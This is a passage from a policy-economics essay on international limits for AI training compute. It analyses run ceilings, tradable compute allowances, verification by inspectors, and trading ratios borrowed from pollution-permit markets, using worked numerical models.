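Holders could still share the work and the cost. Five universities with allowances of 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP each could pool them for one run of 10²⁶ FLOP, but not for a larger one. A company would gain nothing by splitting into subsidiaries, because the limit doesn't depend on how many owners a run has. The authority could track contributions by giving each run a registration number, which every contributor would quote when handing in allowances. The number would have to stay with the model after a sale, because holders could otherwise take turns training the same weights to get around the limit.

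A single training run may use data centres that are far apart. *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, assumes that developers will be able to train large models this way with little loss of efficiency. It makes this deliberately pessimistic assumption to test whether verification would still work. If the assumption holds, inspectors can't treat the work in each building as a separate run.

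### Existing rules applied to the example

The table applies each counting method to the model from the start of this section, regardless of the threshold in the original rule.

| Rule | Later training | Generated data | Training of a distillation teacher | Total for the example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Training Compute Thresholds* | No | No | No | 6 × 10²⁴ |
| SB 53 | Yes | Not specified | Not specified | At least 9 × 10²⁴ |
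| European Commission | Yes | Yes, unless public | No | 1.3 × 10²⁵, or 9 × 10²⁴ if the data is public |
| Scher and colleagues | Yes, but stages may count separately | Not specified | Not specified | 6 × 10²⁴ or 9 × 10²⁴ |
| Full history | Yes | Yes | Yes | 1.3 × 10²⁵ |

The European rule looks like the best starting point for a run ceiling, provided that the count also includes compute used before a model's weights passed to a new owner and compute used to generate data that the developer has published. A full-history rule would close more gaps but would be very difficult to apply.

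The figures are approximate. The European Commission lets developers estimate compute from their hardware as *C* = *NLHU*, where *N* is the number of chips, *L* is the time in seconds, *H* is each chip's peak speed and *U* is the share of that speed it achieves. Earlier examples assumed 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second for each chip, which is about 40% of an Nvidia H100's peak of 9.9 × 10¹⁴.

The guidelines allow an error of 30% of the reported figure. A developer that reported 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP might have used 1.17 × 10²⁵ and exceeded the example ceiling of 10²⁵ FLOP. To be sure that no run exceeded the ceiling, the authority would have to reject any reported figure above about 7.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP or require better measurements.

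The count also depends on how the rules treat number formats. Chips perform more operations per second when they use shorter, less precise numbers. The European guidelines count every operation equally, whatever its precision. Scher and colleagues convert the operations to their equivalent in a standard 16-bit format, then use that figure or the raw number of operations, whichever is higher. Under both methods, using shorter numbers never brings the count below the raw number of operations.

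### Better algorithms and the level of the ceiling

Better algorithms weaken a fixed ceiling at a rate that depends on *g*, the factor by which algorithmic efficiency grows each year. After *t* years, a run of *R* FLOP can match a run of *Rgᵗ* FLOP that uses the original algorithms, so lowering a ceiling of *R* to *R*/*gᵗ* would hold capability steady.

Estimates of *g* vary widely. The nine-month doubling time cited earlier implies a value of about 2.5. Scher and colleagues use 3, from a 2024 paper by Anson Ho and colleagues on language models. That paper gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 5 to 14 months for the time it takes to halve the compute needed for a given performance.

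| Doubling time for efficiency | Yearly gain | What a run of 10²⁶ FLOP matches after three years | Ceiling that would hold capability steady |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 months | 1.8 times | 5.9 × 10²⁶ | 1.7 × 10²⁵ |
| 9 months | 2.5 times | 1.6 × 10²⁷ | 6.3 × 10²⁴ |
| 7.6 months | 3 times | 2.7 × 10²⁷ | 3.7 × 10²⁴ |
| 5 months | 5.3 times | 1.5 × 10²⁸ | 6.8 × 10²³ |

After only three years, the highest and lowest results differ by a factor of about 25. The estimates also predate much of the growth in reinforcement learning, so the current rate could be outside this range. Progress is also uneven. The transformer, the network design used in most current language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to about two years of average progress.

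A fixed ceiling is easy to write into a treaty and lets companies plan ahead, but an authority may be slow to change it once it is law. The European Commission can adjust the AI Act's threshold through secondary legislation. In April, Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported that the Commission had not committed to an update, despite calls from experts and EU governments. Tens of models were likely to exceed the threshold within months. Failing to raise it would subject more companies to the Act's duties, whereas a delay in lowering a run ceiling could allow dangerous models to appear.

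Alternatively, governments could agree in advance to lower the ceiling each year, but they would have to guess *g*. If they chose 2.5 and the true figure was 3, a permitted run would still gain the equivalent of 20% more compute a year. If they chose 5.3 and the true figure was 1.8, a permitted run would lose the equivalent of almost two-thirds of its compute a year, and the ceiling would soon prohibit new models much weaker than existing ones. If compute is counted cumulatively, a model trained at the ceiling in the first year would be above it in the second, so its developer could not train it further without an exemption.

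A lower ceiling would also require inspectors to watch smaller clusters. Scher and colleagues would allow groups of up to 16 H100s, which cost around $500,000 in 2025, outside monitored facilities. They calculate that such a group would need about two years to reach their proposed ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP. If algorithms improved threefold a year for four years, the same chips could produce an equivalent model in about nine days. Scher and colleagues would restrict research on algorithms and limit monitored runs to techniques on an approved list.

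They would prefer to limit capability directly if anyone could predict it confidently before training. Capability tests could still help an authority decide when to change *R*. Each year, it could test models trained with a standard amount of compute and lower the ceiling if they were more capable than the previous year's models.

The draft agreement already includes some of what this would take. Inspectors would monitor medium-sized runs partly to track algorithmic progress. The head of the technical body could change the ceiling immediately if waiting posed a security risk, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the United States and China both approved it. Given the uncertainty about *g*, regular testing seems better than a fixed schedule. The weak point is the veto, which either government might use to protect its own developers.

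### What inspectors need to know

Inspectors can put an upper bound on total compute from the number of chips, their rated speed and the hours they run, but to check the run ceiling they also have to know what the chips were doing. The run ceiling also leaves less room for error. An error of 1% in a world total of 10²⁸ FLOP is 10²⁶, which is a complete run at the ceiling in the earlier example. A hidden cluster of 1,000 H100s, each sustaining 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, would perform about 1.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP in a year. That is only about 0.1% of the world total, but enough to break a ceiling of 10²⁵ with a single run. Scher and colleagues consider data centres with more than 100,000 H100-equivalents hard to hide, and think intelligence services could probably find those with around 10,000. They are unsure about clusters of 1,000 and expect those below 100 to be quite difficult to find.

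*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a RAND working paper that had not been formally peer reviewed, gives the most detailed account of the checks. It distinguishes checking that a developer's declared uses of compute are accurate from checking that nobody has left out a large use or a whole data centre. To check the aggregate allowance, inspectors mainly have to find the data centres and establish how heavily the chips were used. For the run ceiling, they also have to reconstruct a model's history, including its data, its code and the weights it started from.

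Generated data makes that history harder to check. From the outside, a model writing 20 trillion tokens of practice solutions looks much like one answering customers. Inspectors would have to find out where the solutions went under the broad rule, which puts the example model at 1.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, but could concentrate on pretraining under the narrow rule, which puts it at 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. An authority may therefore have to choose between a rule that captures most of the compute behind a model and one it can enforce.

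Baker and colleagues propose six kinds of evidence: security features in chips, devices that intercept data passing between chips, sensors such as power meters, whistleblowers, staff interviews and national intelligence. Power meters mostly help establish how much computing the chips did in total. The intercepted data could show whether a cluster ran only the work its owner had declared. Inspectors could also repeat part of a training run on computers they trust and compare the results.

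Much of this technology is still unbuilt or untested. Baker and colleagues think that, until researchers make substantial progress, states could probably evade the checks that rely on chips and attached devices. Whistleblower programmes and interviews need less preparation, but how well they work depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are.

Harack and colleagues classify rules on data-centre computations as unverifiable today but verifiable after five years of serious effort. In one scheme they describe, states would put special-purpose verification hardware in data centres and build a data centre that they had all checked. Software there could examine confidential material without revealing it to rivals. The material must stay confidential because the code and data that prove the size of a run could also help a competitor reproduce the model.

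A register of chips could be ready much sooner. Scher and colleagues would give states 120 days to list every cluster above the 16-chip limit and require them to update the list at least every 90 days. An authority might therefore be able to enforce the aggregate allowance, at least roughly, years before it could independently confirm the size of each run. Until then, the run ceiling would depend largely on developers' declarations, checked mainly through whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence agencies.

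## How much of the gain from trading survives a run ceiling

A run ceiling would make allowance trading less valuable even if inspectors could measure every run exactly, because some holders would want allowances for runs above the ceiling. A model with two holders and invented numbers illustrates how large the loss can be and who bears it.

### Trading with and without a ceiling

A leader and a follower each start with 50 allowances. One allowance covers some fixed number of FLOP. Each holder divides its compute between its largest training run, *r*, and its other uses, *u*, which include experiments, inference and smaller runs. The value of this compute, in money, is

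- 6 ln *r* + 2 ln *u* for the leader
- ln *r* + ln *u* for the follower

where ln is the natural logarithm. Logarithms rise more and more slowly, so each further unit of compute is worth less than the one before. One more unit in the leader's run is worth about 6/*r*, which is 0.20 for a run of 30 and 0.10 for a run of 60.

Suppose both holders take the market price *p* as given. The leader adds compute to its run until another unit is worth no more than the price, so 6/*r* = *p* and *r* = 6/*p*. By the same reasoning, it wants 2/*p* for other uses, and the follower wants 1/*p* for each of its two uses. Total demand is 10/*p*. There are 100 allowances, so the price is 0.10. The leader uses 60 allowances for its run and 20 for other purposes, while the follower uses 10 for each purpose and sells its remaining 30 for 3.0.

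If the holders couldn't trade, the leader would split its 50 allowances into 37.5 and 12.5, and the follower would split its own into 25 and 25. Trading raises the combined value by 1.93. The payment of 3.0 doesn't affect this figure, because the leader's expense is the follower's income.

Now suppose the authority sets a run ceiling of 30. The leader's run takes 30 allowances, which leaves 70 for the leader's other uses and for the follower. Their combined demand is 2/*p* + 1/*p* + 1/*p* = 4/*p*, so the price falls to 4/70, or 0.057. The leader gets 35 for its other uses, and the follower gets 17.5 for each of its uses. The follower sells only 15 allowances, and its revenue falls from 3.0 to 0.86.

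| | No ceiling, no trading | No ceiling, trading | Ceiling of 30, no trading | Ceiling of 30, trading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leader's largest run | 37.5 | 60 | 30 | 30 |
| Leader's other uses | 12.5 | 20 | 20 | 35 |
| Follower's largest run | 25 | 10 | 25 | 17.5 |
| Follower's other uses | 25 | 10 | 25 | 17.5 |
| Price | – | 0.10 | – | 0.057 |
| Combined value | 33.235 | 35.163 | 32.836 | 33.242 |
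| Gain from trade | – | 1.93 | – | 0.41 |

About 21% of the gain from trade remains under the run ceiling. Each gain is measured by comparing trading with no trading under the same run rule, so it excludes the ceiling's direct effect. Without trading, the ceiling would still reduce total value by 0.40, because the leader would have to move 7.5 units from its run to less valuable uses. With trading, the ceiling reduces total value by 1.92, of which 1.52 is lost gain from trade.

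At the ceiling, the leader values one more unit in its run at 0.20 but could buy an allowance for 0.057. For any ceiling *R* below 60, the gap is

6/*R* − 4/(100 − *R*),

which is 0.143 at a ceiling of 30. Economists call this the shadow price of the ceiling. It is the most the leader would pay, on top of the allowance itself, for permission to make its run one unit larger. It also measures the temptation to cheat. The authority can't read the gap from the market, because the price reflects only what compute is worth in the uses that the ceiling still permits. A low allowance price might therefore coincide with a strong incentive to hide a large run.

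Limits on trade between carbon markets create a similar gap. Quemin and de Perthuis (2018) explain in *Transitional Restricted Linkage Between Emissions Trading Schemes* that when governments link two markets but cap the number of permits that may cross between them, the markets can have different prices. Whoever is allowed to move a permit from the cheaper market to the more expensive one makes a profit, and it is hard to know beforehand who that will be. Under a run ceiling, however, all allowances have the same price, and nobody can legally profit from the gap because holders can't sell permission to exceed the ceiling.

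### Why the surviving share can be large or small

The 21% figure depends heavily on what the leader wants compute for. Under free trade, the leader's run uses 60 allowances, 30 of them for compute above the ceiling. With the ceiling in place, the leader keeps 15 of those 30 for its other work and leaves the other 15 with the follower.

Suppose the leader's weights were reversed, with 2 on its largest run and 6 on other uses, as they might be for a company with a very popular product. Free trade would then give it a run of 20 and 60 for other uses. The price would still be 0.10 and the gain from trade 1.93. A ceiling of 30 wouldn't bind, so the whole gain would survive. The leader would still hold 80 of the 100 allowances.

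The original ceiling was half the size of the run that the leader would choose under free trade. With the weights swapped, an equally strict ceiling would be 10, and about 80% of the gain from trade would survive. If the ceiling were close to zero, 54% of the gain would survive with the swapped weights and almost none with the original ones. With the original weights, the leader and follower would have nothing to trade at that ceiling because, apart from the leader's largest run, their total demand is the same.

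How much of the gain from trading survives depends on how much of the demand for allowances comes from runs above the ceiling and on how much the holders' remaining needs differ. Even if governments prohibited almost all new training, a market could still move compute from a company with few customers to one with many.

The strict limits on training runs collected in *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) range from 10²⁴ FLOP, in the draft by Scher and colleagues, to 10²⁷, in those by Miotti and Aguirre. If the largest runs now use around 2 × 10²⁷ FLOP, as the rough extrapolation given earlier suggests, the loosest limit would halve them and the strictest would cut them by a factor of 2,000. Even if these figures were certain, it would be hard to estimate how much a limit would reduce the gain from trading, because outsiders know little about how laboratories divide their compute.

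The loss may be smaller than in the model, which treats a second large run as just another use of compute. A developer barred from a run of 60 might do two runs of 30 and get much of the same benefit, for example by training one AI model for programming and another for medicine. If two runs of 30 were as valuable as one of 60, the leader would lose nothing under the ceiling.

It may also understate the loss. Logarithms imply diminishing returns, but a larger run could be worth much more to the leader if the best model wins most of the market. Bornstein and Bedi also assume diminishing returns, but to the compute used for answering requests. They treat the allowance price as given, so their model leaves out any effect of a run ceiling on that price.

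### Who would want a strict ceiling

A lower allowance price helps buyers, including the leader, and hurts sellers. In the table below, which uses the original weights, a holder's net benefit is the value of its compute minus what it pays for allowances, or plus what it earns by selling them.

| Run ceiling | Price | Follower's revenue | Gain from trade | Leader's net benefit | Follower's net benefit |
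|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.100 | 3.00 | 1.93 | 27.56 | 7.61 |
| 50 | 0.080 | 2.00 | 1.73 | 27.91 | 7.05 |
| 40 | 0.067 | 1.33 | 1.12 | 27.60 | 6.75 |
| 30 | 0.057 | 0.86 | 0.41 | 26.66 | 6.58 |
| 20 | 0.050 | 0.50 | 0.13 | 24.85 | 6.49 |

The leader does best with a ceiling of 50, even though the ceiling restricts only the leader. At that ceiling, its compute is worth 0.65 less than with no ceiling, but it pays 1.0 less for allowances. Any ceiling between about 39 and 60 leaves it better off than no ceiling. Below that range, the loss from a smaller run outweighs the savings.

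Ellerman and Sue Wing (2000), in *Supplementarity*, found the same effect in plans for trading under the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty. The European Union wanted to limit the permits a country could buy, so that each country would make a minimum share of its emission cuts at home. Ellerman and Sue Wing showed that such a limit works much like an agreement among buyers to hold down the price, even if no buyer intends it. In their main forecast for 2010, a uniform limit had no effect until the minimum share exceeded 53%. Buyers as a group gained most at 70%, and the United States still gained at shares up to 84%. Sellers lost at any share above 53%.

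Governments may misjudge their own interests. According to Ellerman and Sue Wing, two earlier studies had found that import limits would benefit the United States, which opposed them, and would help the European Union, which wanted them, less or not at all. In negotiations over compute, a country with leading developers might likewise resist a mild ceiling that would save it money.

Every binding ceiling leaves the follower worse off, because it loses more from the lower allowance price than it gains from keeping more compute. This matters for proposals like Bornstein and Bedi's, which rely on allowance sales to help small companies. If most buyers wanted allowances for very large runs, a run ceiling would remove much of the income from those sales. In the model, a ceiling of 30 cuts the follower's income from allowance sales by 71%.

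Governments could compensate the follower through the initial division of allowances. At the price of 0.057, the follower would need about 18 more allowances to be as well off as it was without a ceiling. The authority could give the follower 68 and the leader 32, instead of 50 to both. The final use of compute would be the same, but the leader would bear the whole loss from the ceiling. A country that expected to sell allowances might demand similar compensation before agreeing to a low ceiling.

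The interests change if the authority auctions all the allowances. Both companies would then prefer a ceiling of 30 to no ceiling, since the leader's net benefit rises from 22.56 to 23.80 and the follower's from 2.61 to 3.72. The authority's revenue falls from 10 to 5.7, which would leave less money for auditors if officials planned to fund them from the auction, as Christoph proposes.

Some buyers would benefit under either method. A company that only runs finished models, and buys too few allowances to affect the price, would pay 43% less for each one under the ceiling of 30. A rival developer might also support a strict ceiling to stop the leader from pulling ahead, even if the rival lost revenue from selling allowances. The model leaves out this motive because each holder's value in it depends only on that holder's own compute.

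Europe's carbon market shows how a quantity limit can push down a price. From 2008 to 2012, companies in the market could cover part of their emissions with offsets, credits for emission cuts made elsewhere under the Kyoto Protocol. The European Union limited the total to about 1.4 billion offsets. On 22 October 2012, European allowances closed €6.80 a tonne above offsets, compared with an average gap of €4.17 over the year, according to ICIS's *Spreads widen as EU ETS crisis escalates, offset use uncertain* (2012). By the end of 2012, offsets were worth almost nothing.

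In *Explaining the EUA-CER Spread*, Gronwald and Hintermann (2016) attribute much of this gap to uncertainty about whether the supply of offsets would exceed the limit. In their model, the offset price is an average of the allowance price, weighted by the probability that the limit will not bind, and the offset's value outside the European market, weighted by the probability that it will. They doubt that transaction costs, which other researchers had blamed, could explain a fall in the offset price to nearly zero.

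Uncertainty about a run ceiling could affect allowance prices in the same way. If traders thought a ceiling of 30 was as likely as no ceiling, and cared only about the average outcome, they would pay about 0.079 for an allowance before the authority decided. Rumours about the ceiling would then move the price. The price seems unlikely to fall to zero, however, because companies could still use the allowances for inference and smaller runs.

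### When a large holder can move the price

Two holders would be unlikely to take the price as given. The model makes more sense if each represents many holders of the same kind, but in a real compute market a few large developers might do most of the buying. *Market Power and Transferable Property Rights* (Hahn 1984) is the standard analysis of a permit market in which one firm can influence the price. If that firm needs to buy permits, it buys fewer than it would in a competitive market, which keeps the price low. If it has permits to spare, it sells fewer and keeps the price high.

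Suppose the leader behaves this way and there is no ceiling. If it holds *H* allowances, the follower has 100 − *H* and will accept a price of 2/(100 − *H*), so each purchase raises the price of everything the leader buys. The leader does best to stop at about 70 allowances instead of 80, which gives it a run of 53 and lowers the price to 0.067. The gain from trade is 1.69, or 87% of the competitive figure.

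With a ceiling of 30, the same leader would hold about 61 allowances and the price would be 0.051. The gain would be 0.38, about 22% of 1.69. Market power hardly changes the share of the gain that the ceiling eliminates, but the follower loses more of its revenue, which falls to 0.55.

The initial division determines how much this matters. If the large firm starts with the number of permits it would use in a competitive market, it has no reason to trade and so can't gain by moving the price. Hahn (1981) showed that with two large firms, this works only if both start with the amounts they will use. An authority would need to know a great deal about companies' plans to get this right, and governments would probably object to giving the leading company most of the world's allowances.

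A run ceiling also changes how the authority should divide the allowances. The leader would use 80 allowances without a ceiling but only 65 with a ceiling of 30. If the authority gave it 80 and then introduced the ceiling, the leader would have 15 to spare. It could raise the price from 0.057 to 0.070 by selling only about 9 of them. The authority should therefore set the ceiling before it divides the allowances, and may need to change later allocations whenever it moves the ceiling.

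Governments could also have market power. Montero (2009) points out in *Market Power in Pollution Permit Markets* that a government can influence an international permit price even if thousands of its companies trade separately. It might subsidise clean energy to reduce their demand for permits, or tax permit exports to keep supply off the market. In the model, a government that bought allowances for its developers could pay less for them by imposing its own run limit of 50. Other governments might find it hard to tell whether it did so for safety or to save money.

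If holders can save allowances from one year to the next, large buyers lose much of this power, because other holders expect them to return for more and wait for a better price. In a numerical example by Montero, a large buyer of storable permits lowers the starting price only from 0.449 to 0.429, with an efficiency loss of 7%. A large seller raises it to 0.694, with a loss of 28%. Saving would therefore protect small sellers of compute allowances from a dominant buyer, as long as it didn't also let someone save enough allowances to dominate sales.

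A leading developer might buy more allowances than it needs so that competitors can't use them. Economists call this raising rivals' costs. Montero's survey covers several models of it but finds no simple rule for recognising it in trading data. A run ceiling wouldn't prevent such purchases, because it doesn't limit how many allowances a developer can buy in total.

Past permit markets give some reassurance about market power. Four firms received 43% of the allowances issued for 1995–99 in the American sulphur dioxide market, yet Montero reports that two studies using different methods found no sign of market power. Neither study directly compared allowance prices with the cost of cutting emissions. The evidence from a Californian market for nitrogen oxides is less clear, since electricity companies there seem to have used expensive permits to justify charging more for power. A compute market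 may be more vulnerable to market power than either case suggests, because its largest buyers would also be competing to build the best model.

### What the holders' values leave out

The combined value in the model includes only what compute is worth to the two holders, not harm to anyone else. If the leader's larger run would have done more harm than good, preventing it benefits society, even though the holders lose.

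If the model's unit of money is a billion dollars, the ceiling of 30 costs the holders $1.92 billion in total. If raising the leader's run from 30 to 60 added one percentage point to the chance of an accident costing $200 billion, the expected harm would be $2 billion, slightly more than the holders lose. If it added half a point, the expected harm would be $1 billion, and the ceiling would cost more than it saved. The calculation mainly shows how much the case for the ceiling depends on such probabilities, which nobody can estimate well.

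The same reasoning helps the authority choose *R*. If harm depends only on the size of the leader's run, the authority should lower the ceiling until the harm from one more unit equals the shadow price. The shadow price rises from 0.04 at a ceiling of 50 to 0.143 at a ceiling of 30. A ceiling of 30 is therefore too strict if adding one unit to a run of that size causes less than 0.143 of harm, and too loose if it causes more.

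The compute that the ceiling diverts could also cause harm. With a ceiling of 30, the follower's largest run grows from 10 to 17.5, and the two holders' other uses grow from 30 to 52.5 in total. The added danger may be small if the holders spend the extra compute on answering customers, but some of the safety benefit will disappear if they spend it on finding better algorithms.

The holders' values can also be a poor measure of a large run's benefits to society. Part of the 6 ln *r* might be profit from customers the leader takes from the follower, and that profit is worth much less to society than to the leader. But a model that helps researchers find new medicines could be worth far more to patients than its developer earns from it. In that case, an authority that counted only the developer's lost profit would underestimate how much society loses from the ceiling.

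## Trading ratios and discounts for transfers to large holders

A run ceiling doesn't limit how many allowances a holder can buy. To discourage large holdings, an authority could make allowances count for less when they move to a holder that already has many. The trading ratio, *k*, is the number of allowances a buyer must acquire to gain one usable unit of compute. The transfer discount is the share of a transferred allowance that is lost, or 1 − 1/*k*, so a ratio of 1.5 means a discount of one third. Christoph's risk weights are related, but they depend on a developer's safeguards rather than on how much compute it already has.

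### Ratios for pollution that does more harm in some places

Economists developed trading ratios for pollutants whose harm depends on location. *Markets in licenses and efficient pollution control programs* (Montgomery, 1972) analysed two kinds of permit, which *On Marketable Air-Pollution Permits* (Krupnick, Oates and Van De Verg, 1983) calls pollution licences and emission licences.

With pollution licences, the authority decides how much pollution it will accept at each of several places and issues licences for each place. In the notation used earlier, a factory that emits *eᵢ* needs *tᵢⱼeᵢ* licences for place *j*. Montgomery proved that trading then meets the limit at every place at the lowest total cost, however the authority first divides the licences. But a factory whose smoke reaches twenty towns has to buy licences in twenty markets.

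Emission licences give a direct right to emit, and Montgomery allowed any trade that did not increase pollution anywhere. Suppose a tonne from factory A adds 0.2 units of pollution in the only nearby town and a tonne from factory B adds 0.6. B must then buy three of A's licences to emit one more tonne. Montgomery found that trading under this rule reaches the lowest cost only from certain initial divisions of the licences, and sometimes from none. Krupnick and colleagues attribute this to the rule being stricter than necessary, because it prohibits trades that add pollution even where the air is much cleaner than the standard requires. If the authority prohibits only trades that would breach a standard, every initial division can lead to the lowest cost.

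Both systems take the standards as given, whereas Muller and Mendelsohn (2009), in *Efficient Pollution Regulation*, based trading ratios on the harm that emissions cause. They used a computer model to add one ton of a pollutant at one source, trace it through the air to the people and crops it reaches, and put a money value on the damage. They repeated this for six pollutants at nearly 10,000 American sources. In a summary for the Cato Institute, they give the example that Klamath County, in rural Oregon, would have to cut its sulphur dioxide emissions by 50 tons to offset one ton from Hudson County, New Jersey, just upwind of New York City.

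The ratio is the harm from one more ton emitted by the buyer divided by the harm from one more ton emitted by the seller. An earlier draft, *Efficient Pollution Regulations* (2007), shows that trades at these ratios leave total harm unchanged, because the seller's cut prevents as much harm as the buyer's extra emissions cause. Muller and Mendelsohn estimated that the ratios would save between $310 million and $940 million a year in the American sulphur dioxide market, where allowances traded one for one.

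The method needs good estimates of harm. In *Efficient Pollution Regulation*, a published comment on the proposal, Fraas and Lutter (2012) pointed out that the estimated harm from one more ton of nitrogen oxides was negative in many urban counties, meaning that the extra ton would do good. A trading ratio makes no sense in that case, and they warned that trading on such estimates could increase emissions.

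### A ratio that rises with holdings

A factory's location doesn't change when it buys a permit, but the harm from one more unit of compute may depend on how much the buyer already holds, so each purchase could change the appropriate ratio. Suppose a holder with *q* units causes expected harm of *cq*², where *c* is a constant. One more unit then adds about 2*cq*. Under Muller and Mendelsohn's rule, a holder with 60 units should buy three allowances from a holder with 20 for each unit it gains. If harm were proportional to *q*, the ratio would be 1.

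No existing model can estimate these harms for compute as Muller and Mendelsohn's model does for air pollution. An authority would therefore probably choose a simple schedule of bands, which might set a ratio of 1 for holdings of up to 30 units, 1.5 from 30 to 40, and 2 above 40. The table shows what a holder with 20 units would pay to reach 45.

| Part of the increase | Ratio | Units gained | Allowances bought | Allowances cancelled |
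|---|---|---|---|---|
| From 20 to 30 | 1 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| From 30 to 40 | 1.5 | 10 | 15 | 5 |
| From 40 to 45 | 2 | 5 | 10 | 5 |
| Total | 1.4 on average | 25 | 35 | 10 |

The bands work like income tax brackets, with each ratio applying only to the units inside its band. If the ratio for the final holding applied to the whole purchase, the holder would need 50 allowances instead of 35, and a purchase that took its holding just past 40 units would require far more allowances than one that stopped at 40. The ratio also has to depend on total holdings rather than purchase size, because otherwise a buyer could split a large order into small ones.

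Such a schedule makes large holders reluctant to sell allowances they don't need immediately. A company with 45 units that sold 5 would have to buy 10 to get back to 45. It might keep the 5 unused instead, and other holders couldn't use them.

The schedule also treats all of a holder's compute alike. A company that answers millions of customers' requests would face the top ratio even if it never trained a large model. A ratio based on holdings, like a holding limit, therefore suits a government that is more worried about monopoly than about very large runs.

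### A flat ratio in the two-holder model

The example of the leader and follower from the previous section shows how strongly a ratio restrains purchases. The leader's weights are again 6 on its largest run and 2 on other uses, both holders start with 50 allowances, and there is no run ceiling. The leader must now buy *k* allowances for each unit it gains.

If an allowance costs *p*, a unit costs the leader *kp*, so it wants 8/(*kp*) units in total. The follower wants to keep 2/*p*. The leader has 50 units of its own and gains 1/*k* of every allowance that the follower sells, which gives

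8/(*kp*) = 50 + (50 − 2/*p*)/*k*, and so *p* = 0.2/(1 + *k*).

| Ratio | Allowances bought | Units gained | Allowances cancelled | Leader's largest run | Price | Gain from trade |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 30 | 0 | 60 | 0.100 | 1.93 |
| 1.25 | 27.5 | 22 | 5.5 | 54 | 0.089 | 1.32 |
| 1.5 | 25 | 16.7 | 8.3 | 50 | 0.080 | 0.92 |
| 2 | 20 | 10 | 10 | 45 | 0.067 | 0.44 |
| 3 | 10 | 3.3 | 6.7 | 40 | 0.050 | 0.07 |
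| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 37.5 | – | 0 |

A ratio of 1.5 cuts the leader's run from 60 to 50. A ceiling of 50 would do the same, and under either rule the follower sells 25 allowances at 0.08 and earns 2.0. But the leader has 25 units for its other uses under the ceiling and only 16.7 under the ratio, because the ratio cancels 8.3 of the allowances sold. The ceiling preserves 90% of the original gain from trade and the ratio only 47%, so the ceiling is much better if the authority cares only about the size of the run. However, the ratio also reduces total compute by 8.3%, which has some value if total compute also does harm.

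At a ratio of 4, trade stops. The leader can still do a run of 37.5 with its initial allowances, or one of 50 if it used all of them for it. A ratio on transfers does not affect the initial division of allowances. If the authority had given the leader 80 allowances and the follower 20, the leader would do a run of 60 at any ratio, because it would have no reason to buy.

Even for purchases, the ratio can't guarantee a maximum run size. Suppose the authority sets a ratio of 1.5 expecting a run of 50, but the leader's weight on its largest run is 12 instead of 6. The leader buys about 34 allowances and does a run of 62.5, which is larger than its run would have been under free trade with a weight of 6. A fixed limit of 50 would hold at either weight.

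An authority could close the gap in the initial division by applying the ratio when holders use allowances instead of when they buy them. If the leader had to hand in 1.5 allowances for each unit it used, wherever the allowances came from, its run would fall to 40. The initial division would then not affect the result. *Optimal trading ratios for pollution permit markets* (Holland and Yates, 2015) uses this version, in which source *i* hands in *rᵢeᵢ* permits for emissions of *eᵢ*. The authority would need to know who used each unit, but a compute scheme would have to establish that anyway. The leader would object more strongly, since the ratio would reduce the value of allowances it already had.

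### Ratios when costs are uncertain

Trading ratios make total emissions depend on who holds the permits. When permits move to a source with a higher ratio, total emissions fall even though the number of permits stays the same. Holland and Yates show that this makes Muller and Mendelsohn's rule less than ideal when the regulator doesn't know each source's cost of cutting emissions.

In their numerical example, each extra unit of emissions from source 1 does 10 of damage, and each extra unit from source 2 does 12. The regulator knows source 1's costs, but source 2's could be high or low with equal probability. Muller and Mendelsohn's rule sets the ratio between the sources at 1.2. When source 2's costs are high, it buys permits from source 1 at this unfavourable rate, and total emissions fall to 17.59, compared with a rise to 18.41 when its costs are low. Emissions should instead be higher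 when cutting them is expensive.

| Rule | Source 2's ratio relative to source 1's | Total emissions, low costs | Total emissions, high costs | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ratio of damages | 1.20 | 18.41 | 17.59 | 7.38 |
| One for one | 1.00 | 18.00 | 18.00 | 7.25 |
| Best ratio | 1.08 | 18.14 | 17.77 | 7.06 |

The loss is measured against what a regulator with full information would achieve. In this example, one-for-one trading beats the damage-based ratio even though one source does more harm than the other, and the best ratio lies between those two ratios. Holland and Yates find that the damage-based ratio is best only under restrictive conditions. If harm depends on a weighted total of emissions and costs are quadratic, the damage-based ratio is best only if uncertainty about a source's costs, divided by how steeply those costs rise, is the same for every source. The choice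 of ratio may matter little. The worst rule in the example loses less than 5% more than the best one, and in a simulated world carbon market the gains from using the best ratios ranged from substantial to trivial.

Compute has the same problem. The authority probably knows least about the value of the leader's next large run, and the leader would also face the highest ratio. In the two-holder model with a ratio of 1.5, doubling the leader's weight on its run raises the number of cancelled allowances from 8.3 to 11.5. The scheme would withdraw more compute when compute became more valuable. That is a defect if the run is expected to lead to new medicines, but perhaps an advantage if the leader wants the run because it expects a dangerously capable model to result.

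Holland and Yates also warn that individual ratios invite lobbying. A published schedule based only on holdings gives each company less to lobby for, though a company with 39 units would still have an interest in where the top band began.

### A graded price or a fixed limit

A trading ratio makes additional compute more expensive, whereas a ceiling prohibits it. Martin Weitzman's 1974 article *Prices vs. Quantities* is the standard analysis of that choice. In his model, a regulator has to act before it knows how much companies value the activity it wants to restrict. A charge fixes the cost of one more unit but leaves the quantity uncertain, while a limit fixes the quantity but leaves that cost uncertain.

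Suppose one more unit in a run of size *r* is worth 70 − *r* to a developer on average, but the true value is equally likely to be 4 higher or 4 lower. At a size of 50, one more unit causes 20 in harm. The authority can charge 20 per unit or set a limit of 50. With the charge, the developer chooses 54 or 46. With the limit, it chooses 50 in both cases, because another unit would still be worth something to it.

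| Harm from one more unit | Best size if the value is high | Best size if the value is low | Loss with the charge | Loss with the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 at every size | 54 | 46 | 0 | 8 |
| 20 at a size of 50, rising by 3 with each unit | 51 | 49 | 18 | 2 |

If harm rises at a constant rate, a limit gives up valuable compute for no good reason. If each further unit is much more dangerous than the last, a charge that lets the run reach 54 is a costly mistake. Let *b* be the rate at which the value of another unit falls as the run grows, *s* the rate at which its harm rises, and σ² the variance of the regulator's error about the value. The expected advantage of the charge over the limit is then

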